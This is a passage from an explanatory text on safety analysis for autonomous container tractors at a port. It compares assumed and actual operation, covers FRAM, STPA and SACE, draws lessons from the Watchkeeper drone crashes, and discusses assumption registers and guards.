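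The analyst then watches the work on quiet afternoons, on wet nights and when a ship is waiting. Observation helps explain behaviour but is a slow way to measure rates. At 0.02 demands per hour, someone following a single tractor would wait 50 hours on average to see one worker step out. The logs cover all 50 tractors and contain about 16 stops a day for workers stepping out, but they do not show why the workers crossed where they did.

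Interviews can supply the reason, especially if the analyst asks how the last shift went instead of whether staff follow the procedure. People may still leave things out. A technician who expects punishment, for example, may not mention the stopping distance. Steven Shorrock, a human factors specialist, calls what people are willing to tell others "work as disclosed", which may differ from both the procedure and the practice. The analyst should therefore promise confidentiality and check what people report against the logs.

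Suppose a comparison at the port turns up the following differences.

| Assumed operation | What the analyst finds | Evidence | Estimate if only this changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers cross at marked points, 0.02 times per operating hour | They cross between the stacks, 0.03 times per hour | Stop logs, observation | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Technicians clean every scanner before each shift | They skip some on busy nights, and dirt blinds scanners twice as often | Observation, fault records | 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ |
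| The scanner is always on | Supervisors switch it off for 1 hour in 100 to get tractors past parked trucks | Interviews, then logs | 2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| No one directs workers at the blind corner | Workers wave to one another when a tractor comes | Observation | Unchanged while the waving continues |

To judge which differences matter, the analyst recalculates the risk with them included. Switching the scanner off for only 1 hour in 100 nearly doubles the risk, because a scanner that is off detects nothing. With all the changes included, the risk is about 3.9 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per operating hour. This is still within the port's limit of 5 × 10⁻⁷, but most of the margin is gone.

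The waving reduces the number of workers who step into a tractor's path, and the measured demand rate already includes that benefit. The risk would rise if managers moved the crew or banned the habit because no procedure mentions it, so they should record it as a practice the port depends on. For the other differences, they can change the practice, the procedure or the equipment. Ordering supervisors to keep the scanners on will probably fail if parked trucks still block the route, so moving the trucks may work better.

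### Tracing how ordinary variations combine

Hollnagel developed the functional resonance analysis method (FRAM), described in his 2012 book, to trace how differences affect one another, which a list of them does not show. The name comes from resonance in physics, where small vibrations reinforce one another. Unlike someone building a fault tree, an analyst using FRAM starts from everyday activities and looks at how each one varies.

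At the port, the analyst first lists the functions, which are the activities the operation needs, whether performed by people, machines or organisations. Examples include scheduling ships, cleaning scanners, starting tractors, crossing the yard, detecting people and clearing alarms. The analyst then describes each function under six headings, shown here for cleaning a scanner.

| Aspect | Meaning | Cleaning a scanner |
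|---|---|---|
| Input | What starts the function | A tractor returns to the depot |
| Output | What it produces | A clean scanner |
| Precondition | What must be true before it starts | The tractor is parked with its motor off |
| Resource | What it needs or uses up | A technician, water and good light |
| Control | What guides or limits it | The cleaning procedure |
| Time | When it has to happen | In the ten minutes before the next shift |

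Next, the analyst considers how each output varies in practice, starting with its timing and precision. Cleaning may finish late, or the technician may wipe away only the visible dirt. The person handling an alarm may respond with a quick click or a careful look at the camera. The analyst needs observation and interviews to identify this variation, because the procedures describe only the intended output.

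The next step is to link the functions through their aspects. A clean scanner is the output of one function and a precondition for starting a tractor, while the ship schedule determines the time available for cleaning. Suppose a ship arrives two hours early. The scheduler calls for tractors sooner, and the technician has five minutes for each scanner instead of ten. Half-cleaned scanners register dirt as obstacles, which causes nuisance stops, and they may also miss real obstacles. Supervisors receive more alarms and clear them faster, without always looking at the camera. Workers also hurry and take more short cuts. Each adjustment helps to turn the ship round, but the barriers are weakest when people step out most often.

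FRAM doesn't produce probabilities, but it can show which numbers an analyst should stop treating as independent. Suppose a tenth of operating hours follow an early arrival. In those hours, workers step out 0.06 times per hour and scanners fail 5 times in 100. In the remaining hours, both figures stay at their approved values. The estimate is 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour. An analyst who averaged each figure over all hours and multiplied the averages would get 1.7 × 10⁻⁷.

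Finally, the analyst looks for ways to reduce the variation or stop it from spreading. The port could fit an automatic dirt check that prevents a tractor from starting with a dirty scanner. It could also refuse early arrivals when too few technicians are on shift. Reminding technicians to clean thoroughly would not give them more than the five minutes they already have.

### What happened to Watchkeeper

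Watchkeeper is a British Army surveillance drone with a wingspan of almost 11 metres. Its central computer moves the control surfaces, and a crew on the ground sends it commands. The software did not learn and followed rules written by engineers, so the aircraft's history shows how far the actual operation can depart from the assumed one before machine learning adds to the problem. Five of the 54 aircraft crashed between October 2014 and June 2018. In the first crash, according to Shephard Media's *Watchkeeper report details crash factors*, the system registered a landing while the aircraft was still on final approach and pitched it into the ground. In the fifth, according to Forces News' *Military Drone Crashed Into A Tree In Wales, MOD Report Reveals* (2019), the aircraft landed beyond its planned touchdown point and hit a tree near a school.

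In November 2015 the aircraft WK006 crashed while returning to Boscombe Down airfield. The Defence Safety Authority (2016), which runs inquiries into serious military accidents, found that the aircraft's documents set no formal limits on cloud or visibility for the return. They did include a procedure for landing in low cloud, which was meant to be an exception but had become normal. The inquiry panel counted both the lack of limits and the routine use of this procedure as contributory factors. The cloud base stayed at or below 100 feet throughout the flight. The captain had checked the weather limits before take-off and knew he would probably need the low-cloud procedure.

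Supervisors were poorly placed to question this. The Defence Safety Authority found nobody with a Watchkeeper qualification in 11 posts for which one was desirable. The Army and Thales, the manufacturer, described the aircraft as capable of all-weather flight, according to Shephard Media's *Watchkeeper all-weather capability ‘not true’*. After the inquiry, the head of the authority said that nobody should consider it an all-weather aircraft any longer.

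In February 2017 Thales flew another aircraft, WK042, off Wales to test its de-icing system. After a long period in cloud and rain, moisture most probably blocked both of its pitot tubes, the probes that measure airspeed. The flight software reacted to the false readings, and the aircraft pitched up and down, stalled and spun into the sea. It had flown less than 33 hours of its 6,000-hour design life. The Defence Safety Authority (2019) found that the aircraft was within all the environmental limits in its flight permit at the time. It concluded that the designers may have overestimated the aircraft's ability to fly in cloud and rain, which led to inaccurate limits.

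The computer could reject readings from one faulty sensor, but the cloud affected both tubes at once. The design team in Britain did not fully understand the rejection logic. Computers on two earlier flights had recorded cautions about the airspeed equipment that might have warned the team, but nobody had fully analysed the recordings. The Defence Safety Authority thought it highly likely that a more gradual series of trials, with analysis after each flight, would have revealed more of these cautions.

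The documents and the actual operation differed in other ways. The trial's risk assessment counted alerts from the ice detector as a barrier, although the detector was part of the equipment under test. Thales's flying orders said that self-authorisation, in which a member of the flight crew also approves the flight, should not be the norm. The panel examined the previous four months and found that it had become regular practice. On the day, a technical fault delayed take-off by about an hour. The expected landing time also slipped, and the crew did not discuss what this meant with worsening weather on the way.

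Six weeks later, WK043 crashed off the same coast. Its central computer had two sides, and side B was meant to shadow side A and take over if side A failed. The Defence Safety Authority's *Loss of Watchkeeper (WK043) Unmanned Air Vehicle over Cardigan Bay* (2019) concludes that side A probably had a hardware failure and that control then passed to side B, which was still in standby and could not fly the aircraft. The monitor that made the switch could detect that side B was live, but not which mode it was in.

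Test equipment had displayed two fault codes, 644 and 649, before take-off. Either code alone was harmless, but both together meant that side B had received no command to leave standby and would stay in that mode for the whole flight. WK043 had made at least 11 flights with both codes in the six weeks before the crash. It had no working backup on those flights, so any calculation that multiplied the two sides' failure probabilities did not apply.

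The Defence Safety Authority traced the crews' belief that the codes were acceptable to a telephone call in mid-2016, when a systems engineer told the head of crew training that they were. The head of training told the instructors in November, and they told the first Army students early in 2017. Both student pilots on the fatal flight had written it in their notebooks. A maintenance procedure for the codes had been in the electronic manual since 2013, but staff at Thales and the maintenance company were surprised when the panel found it. The equipment safety assessment would not have corrected the belief, because it mainly covered the reliability of individual units and included too little about how they interacted.

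The head of the authority, Lieutenant General Felton, saw common themes in the accidents:

- **Data:** the aircraft recorded a great deal, but engineers did not collect or analyse it well enough, and it had no flight recorder built to survive a crash.
- **Workload:** crews and engineers faced frequent warnings and overcomplicated documents, including 265 pages of flight reference cards, compared with 80 for an Army helicopter.
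- **Incomplete understanding:** neither the Ministry of Defence nor the design team in Britain fully understood how the parts of the system worked together.

A comparison of assumed and actual operation could have exposed the standby fault before the crash. The assumed aircraft always had a backup, but test results repeatedly indicated that the real one did not. The inquiries had the advantage of hindsight, though. Investigators who start from a crash look for the differences that led to it, and their reports do not show how many others were harmless. An engineer reading the same codes in 2016 would have had to pick them out from many others. Janes reports that the inquiries recommended more than 50 modifications, as well as changes to operating processes and flight procedures. Once engineers and crews adopt these, the old comparison no longer describes the system.

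In *Towards a Framework for Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems* (2019), University of York safety researchers John McDermid, Yan Jia and Ibrahim Habli write that Watchkeeper losses far exceeded the prediction. They cite only a private communication for this, and no published source appears to give the predicted rate. The icing trial's assessment often listed the increase in the risk of losing the aircraft as "Not quantified".

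The actual loss rate is uncertain too. In *Written evidence submitted by Mr David C*, David C, who managed the programme's in-service capability between 2020 and 2022, told Parliament that 7 of the 54 aircraft were missing or beyond economical repair. He was giving a personal view. He also reported 1,191 flying hours between November 2018 and November 2022, compared with about 18,000 that the ministry would have expected. The 1,191 hours exclude the period of the first five crashes, so dividing losses by hours would give a meaningless rate. Outsiders therefore cannot check the claim that losses exceeded the prediction, though it may be right.

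### Adding evidence from operating data

McDermid, Jia and Habli proposed their framework partly because systems such as Watchkeeper behave differently from what their designers expect. The framework extends Hollnagel's distinction from work to the whole setting in which a system operates. It has four elements. The real world is the system, its users and its surroundings as they are. The world as imagined is the designers' models and the analysts' lists of hazards. The world as observed is what operational data show. The fourth element, the safety case, draws on the imagined and observed worlds, and its writers should revise it when the two differ.

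The framework's gaps are the differences between these elements. When the imagined world differs from the real one, an analyst may omit a hazard or rely on a barrier that does not work. When the observed world differs from the real one, the data are incomplete or wrong. Nobody can measure these two gaps directly, because nobody has a complete description of the real world, but analysts can measure the gap between the imagined and observed worlds, since both exist as documents or data. McDermid, Jia and Habli suggest using machine learning to find this gap, and then revising the hazard analysis and the safety case. If nobody makes the revision, the safety case can also lag behind both the imagined and observed worlds.

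In an example from hospital medication, analysts first set out how they expected errors to arise. They then used software to build a Bayesian network from patient records. In this kind of diagram, arrows link variables that depend on one another statistically, with probabilities attached. The network showed patterns in nursing that were absent from the safety analysis.

The example shows that records can reveal practices that experts had not listed, but not that those practices cause errors. Nurses may give more attention to sicker patients, for instance, so a link between nursing and harm could reflect the patients' condition. Analysts would have to talk to the staff or run further studies before changing anything. The same caution would apply at the port if a learned network linked detector misses to one cleaning crew, because that crew might work the wettest nights.

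In 2019 nobody had applied the framework to an autonomous system, despite the paper's title. A fuller version, *A Framework for Assurance of Medication Safety using Machine Learning* (Jia, Lawton and colleagues, 2021), again used a hospital example. It compared the errors that experts predicted in giving beta-blockers, which help control the heart's rhythm after chest surgery, with the causes that software found in records. No published study appears to have applied the whole framework to an autonomous vehicle or aircraft in service, so its value for the tractors is plausible but untested.

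### What makes the comparison harder for a changing system

The actual operation keeps changing after the analyst has studied it. Suppose a study in March finds that workers step out 0.03 times per hour, and the rate then grows by 5% a month. By December it will be about 0.047 times per hour, more than 50% higher. The study may also affect what it measures. Workers may use the marked crossings while an observer is present, and managers who act on the findings will change the operation that the report describes. The port therefore has to repeat the comparison, particularly after an update or a new shipping schedule.

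Logs can cover the time between studies, but they contain only the sensor data that someone chose to keep. A tractor logs a stop when its detector or scanner reports an obstacle. If both miss a worker who jumps clear, the log shows an uneventful trip. Software that learns from the logs cannot detect that near miss, or detect that a technician skipped the cleaning if nobody records cleaning. The analyst should list these gaps and look for other evidence, such as reports from workers or separate cameras at busy crossings.

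Learning also makes the account of work-as-imagined less complete. Managers can write down the steps they expect a technician to follow. The developers of a learned detector know the training procedure and can state the result they require, such as missing fewer than 1 worker in 1,000, but they cannot write down the rule the detector uses to recognise people. FRAM's default assumption is that technology varies less than people and organisations do. A detector that retunes itself every night does not fit that assumption, so the analyst has to examine its variation in as much detail as the technicians'.

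An analyst can ask a technician why she shortened the stopping distance and learn that a foreman had complained about delays, but cannot ask a detector why it missed a driver in a dark coat. Software can highlight the parts of an image that seem to have influenced the result, but the highlighting is an estimate and may mislead. The analyst can test a suspected reason by changing only the coat's colour and checking whether the detector now recognises the driver. Such tests show how one version of the detector responds to the cases the analyst thought of, and the analyst needs to repeat them after each retuning.

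### Objections to the distinction and to FRAM

Some critics find a simple contrast between imagined and actual work too crude. At a port, the designer, the manager and the regulator each imagine the work differently. The analyst also learns about the actual work through observations, interviews and logs, so the analyst's account of it is partly imagined too. Shorrock's separate categories for what people imagine, prescribe, disclose and do address part of this objection. The analyst can also record whose assumption each entry describes and where the evidence for the actual practice came from. This will not remove all error, but it lets others check the comparison.

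Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, makes a broader criticism in *Safety III* (2020). Hollnagel contrasts "Safety-I", which concentrates on what goes wrong, with "Safety-II", which studies why things usually go right. Leveson argues that he caricatures Safety-I and that engineers have long designed systems around what should go right. She has a good point about the history, and the planned shadowing by Watchkeeper's backup computer is an example of such design. But her objection does little to weaken the case for comparing assumed and actual operation. She also wants engineers to record the assumptions on which safety depends and check whether they still hold, which is much the same task.

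In *The Emperor Has No Clothes* (2022), Cooper objects that supporters of Safety-II have produced little empirical evidence that it improves safety. This objection is harder to answer because much of the support consists of case studies, and an analyst who finds a difference between procedure and practice has not shown that finding it prevented an accident. A port can still justify comparing the two on the narrower ground that the comparison can reveal errors in its risk estimate. If its supervisors switch the scanner off for 1 hour in 100, the approved estimate is wrong by a factor of two, whether or not Safety-II as a whole reduces accidents.

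FRAM takes time, its diagrams become hard to read as functions multiply, and two analysts may divide the same operation into different functions. It also produces no number that a regulator could compare with a limit. To address this, Patriarca, Di Gravio and Costantino (2017) assigned scores to the variability of each function and ran many random simulations of how the variations combine. This helps an analyst rank the links that deserve attention, but the scores still depend on judgement, and running more simulations does not make them more accurate. It is safer to find links such as the one between early ships and dirty scanners with FRAM, and then measure the rates on those nights from the port's own records.

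## Finding hazards in behaviour not yet seen and limiting it

Comparing plans with practice covers only what people and machines already do. If a future update lets stopped tractors restart by themselves, the existing logs and interviews will contain nothing about it. The analyst can still work out which behaviour would be dangerous, whatever software produces it, and look for ways to prevent it.

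### Working through STPA on the tractor

Leveson designed system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) to find accidents in which no component fails, as well as those that start with a failure. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes a Navy pilot who tried to fire a dummy missile at the aircraft ahead, as the test plan required. The weapon software could switch to a better-placed missile if something blocked the selected one. An antenna was in the way, so the software fired a live missile. Every component did what its designers intended, and an analyst looking only for failures would have missed the danger.

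The analyst first agrees with the port, its workers and the regulator on which losses to prevent, such as a death or damaged cargo, and then names the hazards. One hazard at the port is that a tractor is too close to a person to stop in time. The analyst leaves "the detector misses a worker" off the list because it is only one cause of this hazard, and including it so early would draw attention away from the other causes. The analyst then reverses the hazard to get a constraint on the whole system: a tractor must always be able to stop before it reaches a person.

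The analyst then draws the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system, with commands running down the page and feedback running up. Port managers set schedules for the control room supervisors, who send tasks to the tractors' driving software, which commands the motor and brakes. The scanner also controls the brakes. The developer belongs in the diagram too, because its updates alter the driving software. Each controller acts on a process model, its picture of what it controls, and this model can be wrong. Drawing the diagram may be enough to expose a problem. For example, the port's managers can move encounters to wet nights by changing the shipping schedule, but they receive no feedback about the detector's misses.

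For each command, the analyst asks when giving or withholding it would create a hazard. Leveson and Thomas distinguish four cases: the controller fails to give the command, gives it when it should not, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stops it too soon or continues it too long. Each entry states the context, because a command such as braking is safe in most situations and dangerous in a few. The analyst records unsafe commands even when a safeguard exists, so a missing brake command belongs in the list despite the scanner.

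The analyst then looks for causes, which can lie anywhere in the loop of command and feedback. Thomas (2024) traces the crash of the Mars Polar Lander this way in *STPA Introduction*. Vibration from the lander's unfolding legs produced a false touchdown signal, so the computer's process model showed the craft on the ground, and the computer switched off the thrusters 40 metres up. Engineers expected the false signals, but nobody had put them in the software requirements. Thomas (2025) writes in *Developing STPA Scenarios* that new analysts can get stuck at this step, and wants a formal structure for scenarios so that reviewers can find gaps.

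Finally, the analyst turns each unsafe command into a constraint. In an earlier *STPA Introduction*, Thomas (2020) writes constraints that specify the contexts in which a controller "shall" or "shall not" provide a command. For the tractor's brake command, the constraints might look like this.

| How the command is unsafe | Example | One possible cause | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not given | The software does not brake for a worker in the path | The detector has learned to recognise people by their vests | The tractor shall brake for any person in its path, whatever they wear |
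| Given when it should not be | The software brakes hard for a shadow while another tractor follows closely | The software has no information about the vehicle behind | Each tractor shall keep far enough back to stop if the one ahead brakes hard |
| Given too late | The software brakes when the tractor can no longer stop in time | A new route planner raises the speed but leaves the braking point unchanged | The tractor shall brake early enough for its current speed, load and grip |
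| Stopped too soon | The software releases the brakes while a mechanic crouches in front | The detector loses sight of the mechanic | The tractor shall stay stopped until a person confirms that the path is clear |

The last row describes the restart accident that was missing from the port's event tree. An analyst can find it before any developer writes a restart function, because STPA requires checking how every command might end too early. The same questions apply higher up the diagram, so the hazard analysis also covers changes to the system. For example, a developer could release an update while tractors are moving, or a supervisor could switch off a scanner while people are nearby.

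Leveson and Thomas say their four categories provably cover every way a command can be unsafe, but the analyst still has to think of the contexts. An analyst who never imagines a mechanic crouching in front of a stopped tractor will leave the last row blank.

Leveson and Thomas note that the control structure also does not usually capture purely physical relationships, such as how close together two components are. At the port, the diagram would not show that mud can cover the camera and the scanner at once. The analyst therefore still needs a separate search for shared causes, including a walk around the tractor.

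### Why a constraint can outlast a version

The detector's miss rate of 1 in 1,000 holds only for one version in one mix of encounters. The constraint that a tractor must be able to stop before it reaches a person depends on neither, because it follows from the loss the port wants to prevent and the fact that a heavy moving vehicle can kill. It therefore applies equally to later detectors.

The analyst can lose this advantage by writing requirements that refer to the system's components. For example, "The software shall brake when the detector's confidence exceeds 60%" loses its original meaning once a new detector calculates confidence differently. Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, advise engineers to write top-level safety requirements about behaviour visible from outside the system, without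 mentioning its components.

A constraint may contain numbers that go out of date. A vehicle's stopping distance is *vt* + *v*²/2*a*, where *v* is its speed, *t* the delay before it brakes and *a* its deceleration. Suppose a tractor travels at 5 metres per second, takes 0.4 seconds to react and slows by 2.5 metres per second every second. It travels 2 metres before braking and 5 while braking, so the scanner must trigger the brakes when an obstacle is 7 metres ahead. If an update raises its speed to 6 metres per second, the stopping distance becomes 9.6 metres. If rain halves the deceleration at the original speed, it becomes 12 metres. In both cases the requirement to stop in time is unchanged, but a scanner still set to 7 metres no longer meets it.

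An analyst also can't tell from a constraint how often a version will break it. Even if the port keeps the same constraint through ten updates, it still needs new evidence after each one that the tractors comply. If the operation itself changes, such as when the port starts carrying passengers on the tractors, the analyst has to go back to the losses and look for new hazards.

### Other ways to search

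SACE, the guidance by Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York, focuses on the decisions an autonomous system makes. It defines a hazardous scenario as a combination of what the system is doing, the state of its surroundings and the decision it takes. To find these scenarios, the analyst lists the decision points and, for each one, combines what is really there, what the system's internal picture shows and each available option. Applied to the tractor, the method gives a table like this.

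| Worker in the path | Worker in the tractor's internal picture | Decision | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Continue | Collision |
| Yes | Yes | Slow down without stopping | Collision with less force |
| Yes | Yes | Stop | Worker safe, but the tractor may block others |
| Yes | No | Continue | Collision |
| No | Yes | Stop | Needless stop, and the vehicle behind may hit the tractor |
| No | No | Continue | Safe |

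The top row shows that the port's event tree assumes the tractor brakes whenever the detector works. The tree has no branch for a tractor that detects the worker but keeps driving because its planner puts the schedule first. Hawkins and colleagues leave the system's internal picture out of the finished scenario because a wrong picture is only a possible cause. The scenario "The tractor is driving its route, a worker is in the path, and the tractor continues" therefore remains valid after every retraining.

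The level of detail matters as well. Hawkins and colleagues warn that listing only "people" around a driverless shuttle may miss differences between children and adults that affect safety. At the port, "people" should at least be split into workers in reflective vests and visitors in dark coats. Too much detail makes the number of combinations unmanageable, and they accept that nobody can list every scenario in an open environment such as a city street. Their guidance covers only work done before a system enters service and does not explicitly deal with several autonomous systems working together, as the 50 tractors do.

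Chambers adapted two older methods that start from the design. One is the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which a team takes each part of the design and uses guide words such as "more", "less" or "late" to ask how it might deviate from what the designers intended. The team is usually five or six analysts with a leader, according to *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017). Chambers added guide words for AI, including "misinterpretation", "overconfidence" and "drift". For the factory vehicle, "misinterpretation" prompted the finding that glare could make a shiny floor look like open space, and "bias amplification" prompted the finding that the vehicle could be poor at detecting dark colours. Both faults can occur without a component breaking, so the new words do widen the search for hazards.

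Failure modes, effects and criticality analysis (FMECA) starts from components. The analyst lists how each one could fail and how that would affect the system, then ranks the failures. Chambers scores each failure for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, and multiplies the scores to get a risk priority number. Of the four failures in the worksheet, misreading the surroundings ranks highest, at 9 × 5 × 7 = 315. Deliberate tampering with the sensor input is the most severe but ranks last, at 10 × 2 × 8 = 160.

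These rankings can shift when a system changes. If tampering became more common and its occurrence score rose from 2 to 4, it would move from last place to first. The scores are also judgements on a scale, so a score of 320 does not mean a failure is twice as risky as one that scores 160. Chambers leaves out hardware faults and presents the worksheets as conceptual examples, so they show how an analyst could use the method but do not test whether it finds the right hazards.

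HAZOP and FMECA suit a team that already knows them and has a detailed design, but the team has to revisit the affected rows whenever the design changes. STPA and SACE can start earlier and produce results that depend less on the system's version. None of the four methods explains how a learned detector will go wrong. The University of York's page *Identifying machine learning deviations* lists its practical guidance as "To be determined".

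### What comparisons of the methods have found

Leveson and Thomas, who developed and teach STPA, write that in every evaluation it found all the causes that older methods found and many more, at much lower cost. Independent comparisons have produced less one-sided results.

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, divided 21 students in Stuttgart into three groups of seven. Each group used fault trees, STPA and FMEA (which FMECA extends), each on a different system. The systems were a train's door control, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision warning system. Every combination of method and system occurred once, and the researchers counted the software safety requirements each group wrote.

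| Method | Mean share of all requirements reported | Mean share of requirement types covered | Mean time in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault tree | 0.231 | 0.30 | 88 |
| FMEA | 0.326 | 0.60 | 94 |
| STPA | 0.443 | 0.70 | 116 |

STPA produced nearly twice as many requirements as fault trees, and the most per hour of any method. But it took about a third longer than fault trees, which contradicts the claim that it takes less effort, at least for beginners. The shares are calculated from everything the groups reported, not from a known list of real hazards, so a group could score well by writing a long list. The shares also add up to exactly 1, which would happen if no two methods found the same requirement, or if the researchers counted shared requirements more than once. The students had little experience of safety analysis, and only one group tried each combination.

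Sulaman and colleagues applied FMEA to a car's forward collision avoidance system, compared the results with their earlier STPA of the same system, and concluded that the two methods gave similar results. Their comparison was qualitative and covered a single system.

The study closest to the port comes from VTT, a Finnish research institute. In *Hazard Analysis of an Autonomous Container Handling System*, Heikkilä, Malm and colleagues (2023) applied STPA and HAZOP to a concept for autonomous machines that share a container terminal with other traffic. They judged both methods well suited to the work. HAZOP had the advantage of established tools and standards, while STPA had stricter wording and a system model that helps designers. *Empirical studies of methods for safety and security co-analysis of autonomous boat* (2018) reports that STPA, combined with a version for security, can reveal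 more hazards than an FMEA-based method but can also take longer.

The evidence supports using STPA but not dropping the other methods. It comes from small studies of lists that analysts produced, and none appears to have checked those lists against later accidents. A port with HAZOP experience could reasonably use STPA for commands and decisions and HAZOP for physical equipment.

A longer list of hazards may still rest on an inaccurate picture of the yard. McDermid, Jia and Habli, who set out the framework of imagined and observed worlds, doubt that STPA closes the gap between model and reality. Their doubt is justified, because an analyst draws the control structure from documents, interviews and experience, so it shows the world as imagined. It will omit the workers who wave to one another at the blind corner unless someone has watched them. Leveson and Thomas write that STPA can identify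 "unknown unknowns" early in development. It can reveal consequences of a model that nobody had thought through, but it cannot supply facts that nobody put into the model. FRAM and direct observation can add some of those facts. For the rest, the analyst has to write down the model's assumptions and arrange for someone to notice when one stops being true.

### A register of assumptions

Hawkins and colleagues require engineers to document and validate the assumptions behind a safety requirement. Their example is the gap a driverless car must keep from the vehicle ahead, which depends on the brakes of both vehicles and the grip of the road. For a system that changes, each assumption needs, as well as being documented, an owner, a sign that would show it has failed, and an action agreed in advance.

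| Assumption | Owner | Sign that it has failed | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers enter a tractor's path no more than 0.02 times per operating hour | Yard manager | Logged stops for people exceed that rate | Fence the gaps and recalculate the risk |
| A loaded tractor slows by at least 2.5 metres per second every second | Head of maintenance | A monthly brake test falls short | Lower the speed limit |
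| Every scanner has the approved stopping distance | Head of maintenance | An automatic check at start-up finds a different value | The tractor does not start |
| Every tractor runs the approved detector | Developer | The software's digital fingerprint differs from the approved one | The tractor stays in the depot |
| Rain does not defeat camera and scanner together | Safety engineer | Both miss the same test dummy in rain | Suspend work in rain |
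| Workers warn one another at the blind corner | Shift foreman | The crew moves or the habit stops | Close the corner to tractors |

The owner must have the authority to take the action. A safety engineer who needs the operations manager's permission to suspend work in the rain, with a ship waiting, may not get it in time. Agreeing on the action beforehand also avoids an argument when stopping costs most. The signs here are deliberately simple. Safety indicators would add a threshold and a period of exposure to each.

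The analyst records in the register each assumption that could change, along with the estimates and constraints that depend on it. When the developer announces a faster route planner, the port can look up every entry about speed or braking. Someone should also check the register after each update, new schedule or change of crew, because some assumptions stop being true on a known date.

Some assumptions can fail without anyone noticing. For example, the port could record the assumption that the detector recognises visitors in dark coats, but the logs leave out anyone whom both devices miss. For such assumptions, the port should arrange test encounters that would reveal a failure, or change the design so that safety no longer depends on them.

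### Guards, a smaller operating domain and no learning in service

A guard enforces a constraint without relying on the function it overrides. The tractor's scanner has to command the brakes directly, because a faulty update to the driving software could block a signal that passed through it. A stopped tractor can't move until someone presses a button, which enforces the constraint on restarting.

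If the detector changes every night, the analyst can assume that it misses everyone. The scanner alone must then keep the risk within the port's limit of 5 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per operating hour. Workers enter a tractor's path 0.02 times per hour and half of all collisions kill, so the scanner's highest acceptable failure probability is 5 × 10⁻⁷ ÷ (0.02 × 0.5) = 5 × 10⁻⁵, or one failure in 20,000 demands. If encounters double to 0.04 per hour, the highest acceptable probability falls to one in 40,000.

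This calculation has the great advantage of not using the detector's miss rate. The analyst assumes that the detector fails every time, so the figure stays valid if the detector is retrained or if the detector and the scanner fail from a shared cause. But the port's scanner fails once in 100 demands, which is 200 times too often. With the scanner alone, about 30 people a year would die.

A second scanner of the same type is not enough. If the two failed independently, the pair would fail once in 10,000 demands, which is still twice the acceptable rate. Dirt blinds the present scanner on 0.6% of demands, and if it blinded both scanners together, the pair would fail at least that often. The port can instead make the scanner's task easier by slowing the tractors down and keeping people away from them.

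| Measures | Encounters per hour | Share of collisions that kill | Scanner may fail at most once in |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02 | 1 in 2 | 20,000 demands |
| None, and encounters double | 0.04 | 1 in 2 | 40,000 demands |
| Fences cut encounters tenfold | 0.002 | 1 in 2 | 2,000 demands |
| Fences, and a lower speed | 0.002 | 1 in 10 | 400 demands |

Even the easiest of these targets needs a scanner four times as reliable as the present one, and the port would have to prove that reliability by testing. A regulator might therefore let the port rely partly on the detector, for example by assuming that it misses 1 person in 20 instead of the measured 1 in 1,000. The scanner could then fail once in 1,000 demands at the original encounter rate and speed. This compromise allows for a detector 50 times worse than measured, but it again requires checking each version and looking for shared causes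 of failure.

One of Chambers's worksheets shows how much a risk estimate can depend on credit for AI. A person enters the factory vehicle's path once in ten years, and four layers of protection reduce this to one collision in ten million years. The target is one in a million years. Without credit for the anomaly detection software, the estimate only just meets the target. Chambers also classes the separate laser-based collision avoidance system as AI. Without credit for either, the estimated collision frequency is 100 times the target. The port's task is harder because people step in front of each tractor about 120 times a year.

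The port can also narrow the operating domain. If the tractors stopped work on wet nights, the detector would miss only 1 worker in 2,000, its assumed rate in good light. The estimate would then fall to 5 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per hour, half the baseline, with no change to the software. Hawkins and colleagues describe a less drastic measure, a reduced operating domain, which sets tighter limits under stated conditions. For example, if a driverless shuttle loses its long-range sensors, it may continue at low speed to a place where its passengers can get out. Engineers can also leave the domain alone and reduce what the system does by itself. On wet nights, the port could slow the tractors, have people drive them remotely, or do both.

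A limit on the domain works only if something detects when the tractor reaches it. A rain gauge on the control room roof may stay dry while it rains at the far end of the quay. The port also has to decide what a tractor does when rain starts during a journey, since stopping on the spot may be worse than driving slowly to a parking area.

The simplest way to limit learning in service is to forbid it. The tractors still record images, but the developer trains the next detector in its own workshop and releases it as an update, with a version number and a date. The port then knows which detector is running, and engineers can test it before the tractors use it around workers. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from Britain's Institution of Engineering and Technology, calls for configuration control over data, algorithms and outside code as well as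 hardware and software. Nightly retuning on the tractors makes such control very hard, because a new version replaces the old one before anyone can examine it.

The ban prevents the detector from adapting to a new uniform or to the first snow. In the worksheet for the factory vehicle, Chambers recommends adaptive control as one response to drift. For the tractors, though, adaptation without testing would replace a known weakness with an unknown one. The developer could let a copy of the detector learn on the tractor, disconnected from the brakes, and compare its outputs with those of the approved version. This would keep much of the benefit of learning while letting people decide when the new version takes over.

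### Where guards fail

A guard needs a safe limit it can measure. A scanner can measure the distance to an object, so "stop when something is within 7 metres" is easy to enforce. No instrument measures whether a worker behind a container is about to step out. The scanner cannot detect the mechanic crouching below its beam, or an open trench, which returns no echo where the ground should be. Where nobody can state the danger as a measurable limit, the port has to rely on the operating domain or keeping people out.

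Stopping can itself cause harm. Hawkins and colleagues mark "stop and wait" as a possible obstruction hazard in their table for a robot that finds an object in its path, and they note that a car that stops needlessly at a roundabout could be hit from behind. A tractor might halt under a crane's load or across the route of an ambulance. Suppose the scanners stop a tractor needlessly once every 10 operating hours. The fleet would make 30,000 needless stops a year, and if one in a million led to a fatal collision from behind, they would cause 0.03 deaths a year. This equals the baseline risk, and the original calculation does not include it.

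Needless stops also tempt staff to shorten the scanner's stopping distance. At this rate, they would see around 5,000 needless stops for each miss by the detector. Locking the setting helps, but managers should also reduce needless stops so that the lock stays in place, for instance by moving parked trucks away from the route or fitting a scanner that can distinguish rain from solid objects.

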